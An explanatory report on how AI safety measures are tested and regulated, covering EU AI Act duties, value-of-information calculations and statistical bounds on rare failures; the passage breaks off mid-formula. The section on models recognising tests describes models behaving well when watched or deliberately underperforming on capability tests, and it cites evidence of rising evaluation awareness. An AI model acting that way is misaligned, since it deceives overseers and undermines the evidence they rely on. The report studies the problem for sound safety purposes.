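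Balancing also requires a way to compare what different evaluations reveal, and Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted method exists. The invented tests of the filter were easy to rank because each had a single score. Real evaluations differ in several ways at once. CyberGym covers more flaws, for example, while BountyBench is good at showing where in an attack a model gets stuck. A company could claim that its cheap test is as effective as the regulator's expensive one, and the two sides would have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

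Mougan and colleagues leave three questions to researchers: how much information makes an evaluation suitable, when two evaluations are equally effective, and how to reduce the burden without losing information. They ask people who design evaluations to publish comparisons of effectiveness and burden. Even with good comparisons, they expect regulators will have to make a value judgement about which differences matter. They define informational value by what an evaluation reveals about a risk, whereas in decision theory a measurement has value only if it could change a decision.

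### What the Code of Practice asks for

Companies can already follow some of these ideas through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The opening principles of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (republished by the Future of Life Institute) include scrutiny in proportion to the systemic risk, and precaution where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

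Measure 1.2 contains a version of the tiered rule. Companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points, such as after a certain amount of training, and look more closely if incident reports or the results justify it. A company must still complete the full assessment at least once before it puts a model on the market.

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations in the full assessment to be at least state of the art and to suit both the model and the risk. They must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is useful for rare failures because a fixed list of questions can only reveal the problems its writers thought of.

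Under Appendix 3, testers must try to bring out everything a model can do, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. This makes a model's failure on a capability test stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. But the appendix does not apply to the lighter-touch tests, so a poor result on one of those may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard.

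The most important provision for AI safety interventions is Appendix 3.3. It requires companies to test their safeguards, including against people trying to get past them, and to test more thoroughly the more the case for the model's safety depends on them. A filter needs thorough testing if it is the only thing stopping a model from explaining how to make a weapon, but much less if the model doesn't have that knowledge. This requirement directs effort to safeguards whose failure would matter, which the Phillips criteria for choosing courses do not do.

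The appendix is less exact about how much testing this means. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but gives no minimum number of test cases. The Code's glossary mentions "large enough sample sizes" and statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists) only as examples of how to show that a result is sound. A company could therefore spend 20 days testing a filter on a few thousand requests and still know little about a failure that happens once in a million requests.

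Companies must also bring in independent evaluators unless they search and cannot find anyone qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify for the second exception, the newer model must score no higher on light benchmarks of capability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and have no known differences that would materially raise it. These criteria are reasonable for capabilities, but they are more likely to miss a rare failure. A change in training could raise the failure's rate from one in 10 million to one in 100,000 without affecting any benchmark score, and the company would know of no difference because it had never run a test that could find one.

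### What the Commission can require, and what it has done

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice", but if those are not enough, it can demand information, require a company to reduce a risk, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows this when the information a company has supplied is insufficient, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the same access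 as the company's own staff. It may also tell the company to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. The Commission must specify the access it wants, partly to keep the demand proportionate. It may also set a minimum speed and capacity, which would help it find rare failures because that takes many requests.

Under Article 101, a company that breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the offence.

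By early December 2026, the Commission was known to have used these powers only to ask questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

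Bloomberg reports that the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's hacking incidents, and Virkkunen said that it sent them further questions on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Both companies had filed reports, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, even a count of past failures may be too low.

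In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act contains exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, it may have to explain how much assessment would have been enough.

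## When a measurement is worth its cost

According to decision theory, another test is worth running if its results would improve the decision by more, on average, than the test costs. That average gain, before subtracting the test's cost, is called the value of information.

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) shows how a manager can calculate what a test is worth before making a choice, such as whether to accept a batch of parts when an unknown fraction is defective. The manager lists her possible actions, the situations she might be in, how likely she thinks each situation is, and what each action would gain or lose in each one. She then works out which action she would choose after each possible test result. If she would choose the same action after every result, the test is worth nothing to her, however much she would learn from it.

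In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the information in a piece of news depends only on how improbable it was. The Stanford engineer Ronald Howard pointed out in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that, on this measure, losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally informative if they are equally likely (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984).

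The value of information is a single dollar figure, unlike the comparisons that Mougan and colleagues describe, but it applies only to one decision by one decision maker. The same test may be worth millions to a regulator and nothing to the company that runs it.

### A filter that may not be needed

Suppose a company's model will answer a billion requests next year, and a filter would cost $2 million. The company knows that the filter would halve the rate of a failure that costs $50 million each time, but it doesn't know the rate. It believes there is a 10% chance that the unfiltered model fails this way once in a billion requests, and a 90% chance that it never does.

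If the model fails once in a billion requests, the company should expect one failure in the year, and the filter would save an expected $25 million by halving the rate. There is a 10% chance that the model fails this often, so the filter's expected benefit is $2.5 million. That is $500,000 more than it costs, so the company should buy it.

For a choice like this, Raiffa and Schlaifer define a break-even value, at which both actions are equally good. Here it is a failure rate:

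break-even rate = cost of the filter ÷ (exposure × share of failures prevented × severity)

The break-even rate is $2 million ÷ (1 billion × 0.5 × $50 million), or one failure in 12.5 billion requests. The company's average estimate is higher, at one in 10 billion (a tenth of one in a billion). The filter is worth buying as long as the chance of the higher rate is at least 8%.

Howard next imagines a clairvoyant who knows the answer and offers to sell it. The table shows the company's net gain in each case.

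| | Model fails once in a billion requests (10%) | Model never fails (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the filter | +$23 million | −$2 million | +$0.5 million |
| Do without it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the clairvoyant, then decide | +$23 million | 0 | +$2.3 million |

Perfect information raises the average gain from $0.5 million to $2.3 million, so it is worth $1.8 million. That value comes entirely from the 90% chance of saving $2 million on a filter the company doesn't need. No real test can be worth more than perfect information, so Raiffa and Schlaifer use this figure as a ceiling on what to spend on testing. Howard compares this ceiling to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine against which engineers judge real ones.

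Suppose the company can test the unfiltered model on 100,000 requests. If it sees a failure, it will buy the filter. If it sees none, it learns very little, because even at the higher rate the test has only a one in 10,000 chance of showing a failure. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 10% to 9.9991%. That is still above 8%, so the company buys the filter anyway. Since both results lead to the same purchase, the test is worth nothing.

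A test with no failures would have to be far longer to change the decision. At the higher rate, the chance that *n* requests produce no failures is about *e*<sup>−*n*/1,000,000,000</sup>, and seeing no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by that chance. Lowering the probability from 10% to 8% means lowering the odds from 0.111 to 0.087, which takes about 245 million requests without a failure.

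Even beyond that point, a test may not pay for itself. A test of a billion requests has a 90% chance of saving the company $2 million on an unneeded filter. But there is also a 3.7% chance that the model is dangerous and the test finds no failures, in which case the company forgoes a net gain of $23 million. The test is therefore worth about $950,000. If each request costs a tenth of a cent to run and grade, the test costs $1 million, which is more than it is worth, and no other length of test pays for itself either. At a hundredth of a cent per request, a test of 3 billion requests would cost $300,000 and be worth about $1.7 million.

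### Which interventions deserve more measurement

If a company would adopt a harmless intervention anyway, measuring its effect can save at most the intervention's price. Cheap safeguards with little downside may therefore be worth adopting without measuring their effect. For example, a hospital could instruct a software agent to ask a staff member before deleting a record. Writing the instruction takes a few minutes, and a study of whether it prevents disasters would cost thousands of times more.

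The value of a test also depends on what the company would do without it. Suppose the filter costs $3 million instead of $2 million. Its expected benefit is still $2.5 million, so without the test the company would not use the filter. A single failure in the test would reverse that decision and lead to a net gain of $22 million. A test of 100,000 requests has only a one in 100,000 chance of finding a failure, so it is worth $220. At a tenth of a cent per request, it costs $100 and is worth running. If the filter costs $30 million, the test is worthless again, because the filter costs more than it could save even at the higher rate.

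The example so far has assumed the company knows that the filter halves the failure rate. If it is unsure about this too, it may gain more from testing the filter than from testing the model. Suppose the $2 million filter has a 50% chance of stopping every failure and a 50% chance of stopping none. The expected benefit is still $2.5 million. Knowing whether the filter works would be worth $1 million, because half the time it would keep the company from spending $2 million on a useless filter. Knowing the failure rate would be worth more, $1.8 million, but testing the filter costs far less. The company can send the model deliberately dangerous requests with the filter on and off. A few requests are enough if the filter stops either everything or nothing, but detecting a partial effect takes more. As with any hard test, the result may not hold for ordinary use.

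Knowing both the failure rate and the filter's effect would be worth $1.9 million, much less than the $2.8 million sum of their separate values, because either fact alone is often enough to rule out the purchase. In Howard's own example, learning both facts is instead worth slightly more than the sum. A company bidding for a contract is unsure of its costs and of its rivals' lowest bid. Learning the rivals' bid is worth 27 times as much as learning its own costs, although the uncertainty about the bid is only twice as wide, because the company would then know how much it can charge and still win.

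A safeguard that can do harm needs more careful measurement, because wrongly adopting it can lose the company more than its price. It may displace something better. Suppose the company believes the filter makes human review redundant and cancels a review that prevented 80% of failures. The expected harm rises from $1 million to $2.5 million a year, even though the filter halves the failure rate. The safeguard may also create false confidence. If managers trust the filter so much that they open the model to three times as many users, the expected number of failures rises by half. A test of the filter alone would miss both problems, so the company should compare the whole system before and after the change.

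### What AI evaluations cost

Computing costs depend heavily on the model and the length of the task. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that, at April 2025 prices, a set of science questions cost 57 cents to run on Meta's Llama-3.2-90B and $81 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the cost ranged from $9 on DeepSeek-R1 to $1,265 on GPT-4.5. A full GAIA run on a leading model can cost $2,829 before any savings from reusing earlier computation, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). On identical tasks, costs varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up.

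Agents are expensive to evaluate because they take many steps on each task. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of programming tasks, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three leading models. Thirty passes during development would cost more than $66,000. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. At that price, the 245 million clean tests in the filter example would cost about $450 million. Perfect information is worth $1.8 million in that example, which would buy fewer than a million tests.

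Some researchers are trying to make agent tests cheaper by predicting the outcome before a run ends, as in *EarlyEval*, or by using fewer tasks, as in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). These methods can help a buyer choose between agents, but they are riskier for detecting rare failures. If an agent deletes a hospital's records in the last step of a long task, a prediction made before that step could miss the failure.

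Expert time can cost more than computing. Five specialists paid $1,000 a day for 20 business days, the minimum the Code of Practice suggests, would cost $100,000. That is two and a half times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on all their runs.

Delay adds to the cost of a measurement. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, gives a theorem that it is always better to postpone a decision to see free evidence that might change it, but waiting is rarely free. If the company runs its model without the filter for three months while it tests, it saves $500,000 on the filter but adds $625,000 in expected harm. It can avoid the added harm by installing the filter before it tests. If it postpones the model's release instead, it loses sales, which is a likely reason testers get so little time. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), some testers say they now have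 days instead of weeks to study a model before release.

The test itself may also cause harm. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director testing a new drug. The experiment affects how many of its own patients are cured, so he can weigh much of its harm against its benefit in the same unit, patients cured. AI companies can similarly include the risk of an escape like the one that hit Hugging Face in a test's expected cost. A one in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss adds $50,000.

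### Guessed probabilities and enormous losses

The 10% in the filter calculation is the company's guess, because it has no data from which to calculate the probability of such a rare failure. A different guess may lead to a different decision. The usual response is to run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other values to see which conclusions still hold. The table shows the results for the $2 million filter that halves the failure rate.

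| Chance that the model fails once in a billion requests | Expected benefit of the filter | Decision without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of testing 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.25 million | Do without | $0.23 million | $23 |
| 5% | $1.25 million | Do without | $1.15 million | $115 |
| 10% | $2.5 million | Buy | $1.8 million | 0 |
| 20% | $5 million | Buy | $1.6 million | 0 |
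| 50% | $12.5 million | Buy | $1 million | 0 |

The decision to buy depends on the guess about the risk, and changes at 8%. But the short test is worth less than $200 whatever the guess, so two managers who disagree about the risk can still agree that this test will not settle whether to buy.

Raiffa and Schlaifer reply to the objection more aggressively, arguing that a manager who refuses to state her probabilities still acts on them, but without examining them. In their view, conventional statistics is no less arbitrary, since its users treat thresholds of 5% and 95% with the "superstitious awe" that other people have for the number 13. This is a good argument for writing the probabilities down, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

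A more serious problem is that the company considered only two failure rates and two actions. Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that an engineer has misconfigured the model so that it fails once in 10,000 requests. A test of 100,000 requests would almost certainly expose the mistake, and fixing it before release would prevent at least one $50 million failure. The test is then worth at least $50,000 and costs only $100. Raiffa and Schlaifer admit that choosing which actions to consider, the first step in any analysis, is purely intuitive. A company should therefore be suspicious when its analysis shows that a cheap basic test is worthless.

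When a safeguard is cheap and harmless, the greater severity of a failure is a reason to adopt it but doesn't justify studying it for longer. Suppose the failure costs $50 billion instead of $50 million. The filter's expected benefit rises to $2.5 billion, and it is worth buying if there is even a one in 12,500 chance of the higher rate. But perfect information about whether to buy it is still worth only $1.8 million, because the most the company can save is the price of an unneeded filter.

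Greater severity does make measurement more valuable when the company is deciding whether to release the model at all. With the filter in place, the expected harm is still $2.5 billion a year. If the model would earn $1 billion, the company should not release it on the current evidence. Perfect information would be worth $900 million, because there is a 90% chance that the model is safe to sell. Even at a tenth of a cent per request, a test of 3 billion requests would cost $3 million and be worth about $780 million if the test requests resemble real ones.

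These calculations assume that a $50 billion loss is exactly 1,000 times as bad as a $50 million one. Raiffa and Schlaifer allow a decision maker to drop that assumption, and a company probably should if the larger loss would bankrupt it. The calculations also count every loss in full, whoever suffers it. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage from a $50 million failure, the filter is worth just $250,000 to the company, so it will not buy the filter.

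Howard addressed the ethical problem in *On Making Life and Death Decisions* (1980), arguing that only the person at risk, or someone that person has chosen, may use such methods to decide about risks to the person's life. Anyone who wanted to impose more than a certain risk on others would need their consent or enough insurance to pay for the harm. A regulator could apply the same idea to AI by setting a maximum failure rate that applies even when a company's own calculation favours going ahead.

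### When a company uses the analysis to avoid testing

A company that dislikes testing could choose its numbers to show that no test is worth the money. One protection is to require it to publish those numbers, along with the test results that would change its decision. The company in the filter example has a good reason to skip the short test, because it will buy the filter whatever the result. A company that refuses both the test and the filter can't give that reason, and would have to explain why it still wouldn't buy the filter after a failure in the test.

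A company may also undervalue a test by considering only its immediate decision. The billion-request test was worth $950,000 for one year's decision and cost $1 million. If the model and its failure rate stay the same for five years, the test could be worth up to $4.75 million, though somewhat less in practice because the company will also learn from its own traffic. If ten companies use the same model for the same kind of work, the result for one year could be worth $9.5 million to them together, so they would all gain by splitting the cost of a test that none of them would buy alone.

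Other researchers reuse evaluation results when they can get them. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of their agent runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* took seven of its eight benchmarks from their leaderboard, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) used 58,197 records from the same leaderboard to study how to choose an agent on a limited evaluation budget. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and a shared repository for such results, partly so that researchers can see which risks nobody is measuring.

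Private firms share their test results less often. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that high costs have made independent and academic benchmarking unaffordable and led to the rise of firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only some of their data. Developers also have a reason to withhold embarrassing results, even ones that would help competitors avoid the same failure. A regulator that wants such tests may therefore have to require them, or pay for them and publish the results.

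## What a run of tests without a failure shows

If the company with the output filter tests it and sees no failures, it can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence, usually 95%. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests. If 1,000 test requests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 failures a day at 100 million requests a day.

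### The rule of three

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it takes only a few lines to derive. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, shrinks as the failure rate *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For a small failure rate, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

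To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the company needs 3 million tests without a failure. These would cost $3,000 at a tenth of a cent per request. For a software agent, they would cost $5.5 million at the $1.84 per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test runs would have no failures. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. A filter must fail much less often than once in a million requests to have a good chance of passing a run of 3 million tests. A filter that fails once in 2 million requests has a 78% chance of failing at least once in the run, and one that fails once in 10 million has a 26% chance.

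If one failure occurs, the run still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a higher one. The bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing at most one failure in *n* tests is 5%, which is about 4.74/*n*. For two failures it is about 6.30/*n*. To support an upper bound of one in a million, the company would need 4.74 million tests with one failure, or 6.30 million with two.

These formulas are good approximations. The table compares them with the exact binomial calculation and a Bayesian one for a test of only 100 requests. A Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it with the results. Here, every rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally likely.

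| Failures in 100 tests | Approximate bound | Exact binomial | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00% | 2.95% | 2.92% |
| 1 | 4.74% | 4.66% | 4.61% |
| 2 | 6.30% | 6.16% | 6.10% |

With millions of tests, the three columns are practically identical. The Bayesian can also say that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which is usually what people want to know. But her answer depends on her choice of prior. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, the bound after a run without failures is about 1.92/*n*, a third lower on the same evidence.

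### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Seeing a single failure would take an average of about 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the limit would require 30 billion hours without a failure.

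Butler and Finelli, of NASA, also considered whether developers could extrapolate from their progress in fixing bugs. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that anyone can claim only relatively modest reliability on scientific grounds. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

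AI companies can test much faster than real time, which gives them an advantage over aircraft makers. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could be tested to the aircraft standard in 16 days. A company can similarly run thousands of copies of a chat model at once. That makes it feasible to bound the failure rate at one in a million, but for the failure that happens once in 10 trillion requests, the company would need 30 trillion tests without a failure, which would cost $30 billion. Butler and Finelli also warn that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

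In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of test driving three different claims about self-driving cars would require. As benchmarks, they used American drivers' 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
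| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover them, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the 11 billion miles would rise to 215 billion. A developer could shorten the 275-million-mile test by accepting a lower confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, at which 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but half of all fleets exactly as deadly as human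 drivers would then pass.

Estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, however rare they are. For a filter that fails once in a million requests, that requires about 96 million tests. Showing only that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, which is 32 times fewer.

Driverless fleets have since covered nearly the distance in the first cell of the table. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. If we count that death regardless of fault and assume there were no others, the upper bound is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still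 above the human benchmark. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

For less severe crashes, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or worse, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These differences are far larger than the 20% that Kalra and Paddock assumed, so they became clear much sooner. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS, the US car insurers' research institute, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The study covered four cities, and in one of them, Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', according to Clubic.

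This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument that developers could not drive enough test miles before release. Waymo gathered its evidence by putting driverless cars on public roads, where a less safe system would have injured people while the company was still finding out how safe the cars were.

### How AI systems break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same after testing. Any upper bound needs assumptions of this kind. DNV, for example, makes its bounds for cars and drones conditional on a realistic simulator and a realistic mix of operating conditions. All of these assumptions are doubtful for AI systems.

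Testers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of questions, so the results are not independent. Suppose the company's 3 million requests consist of 3,000 basic questions, each in 1,000 versions. If the wording never affects whether the filter fails, the company has in effect run 3,000 tests, and the bound is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. If failure depends on both the question and the wording, the bound lies between these two. To account for such correlation, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 3 million tests are equivalent to about 273,000 independent ones, for a bound of roughly one in 91,000.

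A bound also doesn't cover kinds of requests that the testers left out. Suppose the tests represent 99% of real traffic but omit a language in which users write the other 1%. A filter could pass every test and still fail on every request in that language, or one in 100 requests overall. Even if the company can safely assume that the filter fails on no more than one in 1,000 requests in that language, those requests could cause ten times as many failures as the bound allows for all the others. Waymo's record has a similar gap, because its human benchmarks exclude freeways. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars deal with construction sites.

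Malicious users make this worse by searching for failures the testers missed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a failed attempt to find a dangerous capability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several. A bound from the original tests, though correct for users with the same tools, would have been badly wrong for users with better ones.

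Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing can in principle measure the risk of misuse if the testers are better than the attackers at finding weaknesses, as they might be if, for instance, they can use a version of the model without safety training. But Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations fall short of this and that well-funded states may be able to outdo any tester.

A clean run is also evidence only about the version that the company tested. If the company finds one failure in 3 million requests, fixes the cause and runs the same requests again without a failure, the second run is not a fresh test, because the company has just adjusted the filter to pass it. New requests make a better test, but a filter can still pass by chance if the company tests repeatedly. A filter that fails once in a million requests has a 5% chance of passing each fresh run of 3 million. If the company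 keeps making changes that don't help and testing again, it has a better than even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts. The company should therefore report every run, including the ones with failures.

This problem arises even when an update looks harmless. A company that changes its model every month needs 3 million new tests each month to maintain the same bound, unless it has good reason to believe that the change could not have raised the failure rate. Kalra and Paddock make a similar point about cars, where verifying each improvement would take many millions of miles of driving.

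### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car component, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model with harmful aims might recognise a test and behave well, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. They conclude that a staged opportunity to misbehave can expose an untrustworthy model but can never show that a model is trustworthy.

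In 2024, the argument that models might notice tests was not supported by measurements, but there is now evidence that they do. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models became more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. During one OpenAI training run, the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6%. Models may recognise tests more often than this, because they can do so without mentioning it. A model may also mention the possibility without changing its behaviour.

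How much this affects the bound depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognises a random 20.6% of them and always behaves well on those, the other 79.4% are still informative, and the bound rises only from 3/*n* to about 3.8/*n*. But recognition is unlikely to be random. A tester's request for help with a weapon may look more artificial than a request for a recipe. If the model recognises every test it would otherwise have failed, 3 million clean results are no evidence about how it responds to real criminals.

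Tests built from real conversations, like those of Williams and colleagues, should be harder to recognise as tests. But real conversations contain few dangerous requests, so a company that wants many tests with dangerous requests will probably have to write some itself.

### Mistakes by the grader

The calculation so far assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. If it misses 20% of failures, the detected failure rate is 0.8 times the true rate. The upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no detected failures is then 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*, and the company needs 3.75 million tests instead of 3 million.

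A company can make up for a grader that misses one failure in five by running a modest number of extra tests, provided that it knows the miss rate. It can estimate that rate by mixing known failures into the test and counting how many the grader finds, but the known failures may be easier to spot than the unknown ones. Extra tests won't help if the grader can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, perhaps because it involves chemistry beyond the grader's ability.

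False alarms cause a different problem, because somebody has to check them. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, a test of 3 million requests produces about 3,000 false flags. Checking them at two minutes each takes 100 hours, and the company can still get its bound of one in a million. If nobody checks them, the company has to treat all 3,000 as possible failures, and its bound is about one in 970. An automatic grader alone therefore can't support a failure rate much lower than its false-alarm rate.

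The rule for which incidents count can matter more than the size of the sample. Operators of driverless cars must report even trivial contact, whereas people mostly report crashes that cause injuries or substantial damage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how the insurers' researchers read each driverless incident report and judged 78% of the incidents too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police. With those incidents excluded, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. If the 78% share holds for Waymo, counting every incident would have given its cars about 45% more crashes than human drivers.

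Waymo also has to raise its human benchmark to account for missing crashes, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, so the conclusion does not depend on the 32% being exact. A company can check its own results similarly by repeating the calculation on the assumption that its grader is worse than it thinks.

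### What a clean run does support

Running tests without a failure is a cheap way to rule out frequent failures. After 300 tests with no failures, a company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Those tests cost 30 cents for the chat model and about $550 for an agent at $1.84 per test.

Clean tests can also be enough for a system that few people use. To be confident that the expected number of failures is below one, a company needs about three times as many clean tests as there will be uses. A specialist tool with 1,000 uses a day has 365,000 uses a year, so 1.1 million clean tests would cover it for a year. The chat model receives 365,000 requests in about five minutes, and covering it for one day would take 300 million tests. (Predicting the next period from a clean record in actual use raises further questions.)

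When testing alone can't show that the failure rate is low enough, the company can combine the results with evidence about the design. Suppose its engineers have examined how the filter works and how earlier versions performed. They estimate a 90% chance that the filter is sound, with a failure rate of one in 10 million, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that raises the rate to one in 100,000. The company then runs 300,000 tests and sees no failures. A flawed filter would pass them all only 5% of the time and a sound one 97% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to 0.6%. The average failure rate, weighted by the chance of each case, falls from about one in 920,000 to one in 6.4 million. From the tests alone, the company could claim a rate no better than one in 100,000.

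The weakness is that the figure of one in 10 million comes entirely from the engineers. If a sound filter really fails once in a million requests, the same tests would still have a 74% chance of finding no failures, so they would probably miss the mistake. The tests are useful for finding the flaw the engineers described, but they hardly check the engineers' estimate of the failure rate without that flaw.

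Claims about backup systems need particular care because the systems may fail together. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But if the same disguise works against both, the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two filters trained on the same examples may well miss the same requests too.

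The company can avoid assuming independence by running the second filter on the requests the first one misses. Suppose the first filter misses 1,000 of a million dangerous requests and the second catches all 1,000. By the rule of three, the second filter misses at most 3 in 1,000 such requests, so the pair misses at most about 3 in a million. Testing both filters together on all million requests would give the same bound. Running the second filter only on the first one's misses saves some computing, but the company still needs the full million requests.

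## How many tests it takes to detect an intervention's effect

Showing that the filter reduces failures usually takes many more tests than showing that few failures get past it. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Detecting that a filter has halved a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 942,000 tests.

### The sample-size formula

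Suppose the company sends one random set of requests to the model without the filter and another to the model with it. If the failure rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of tests it needs in each group is about

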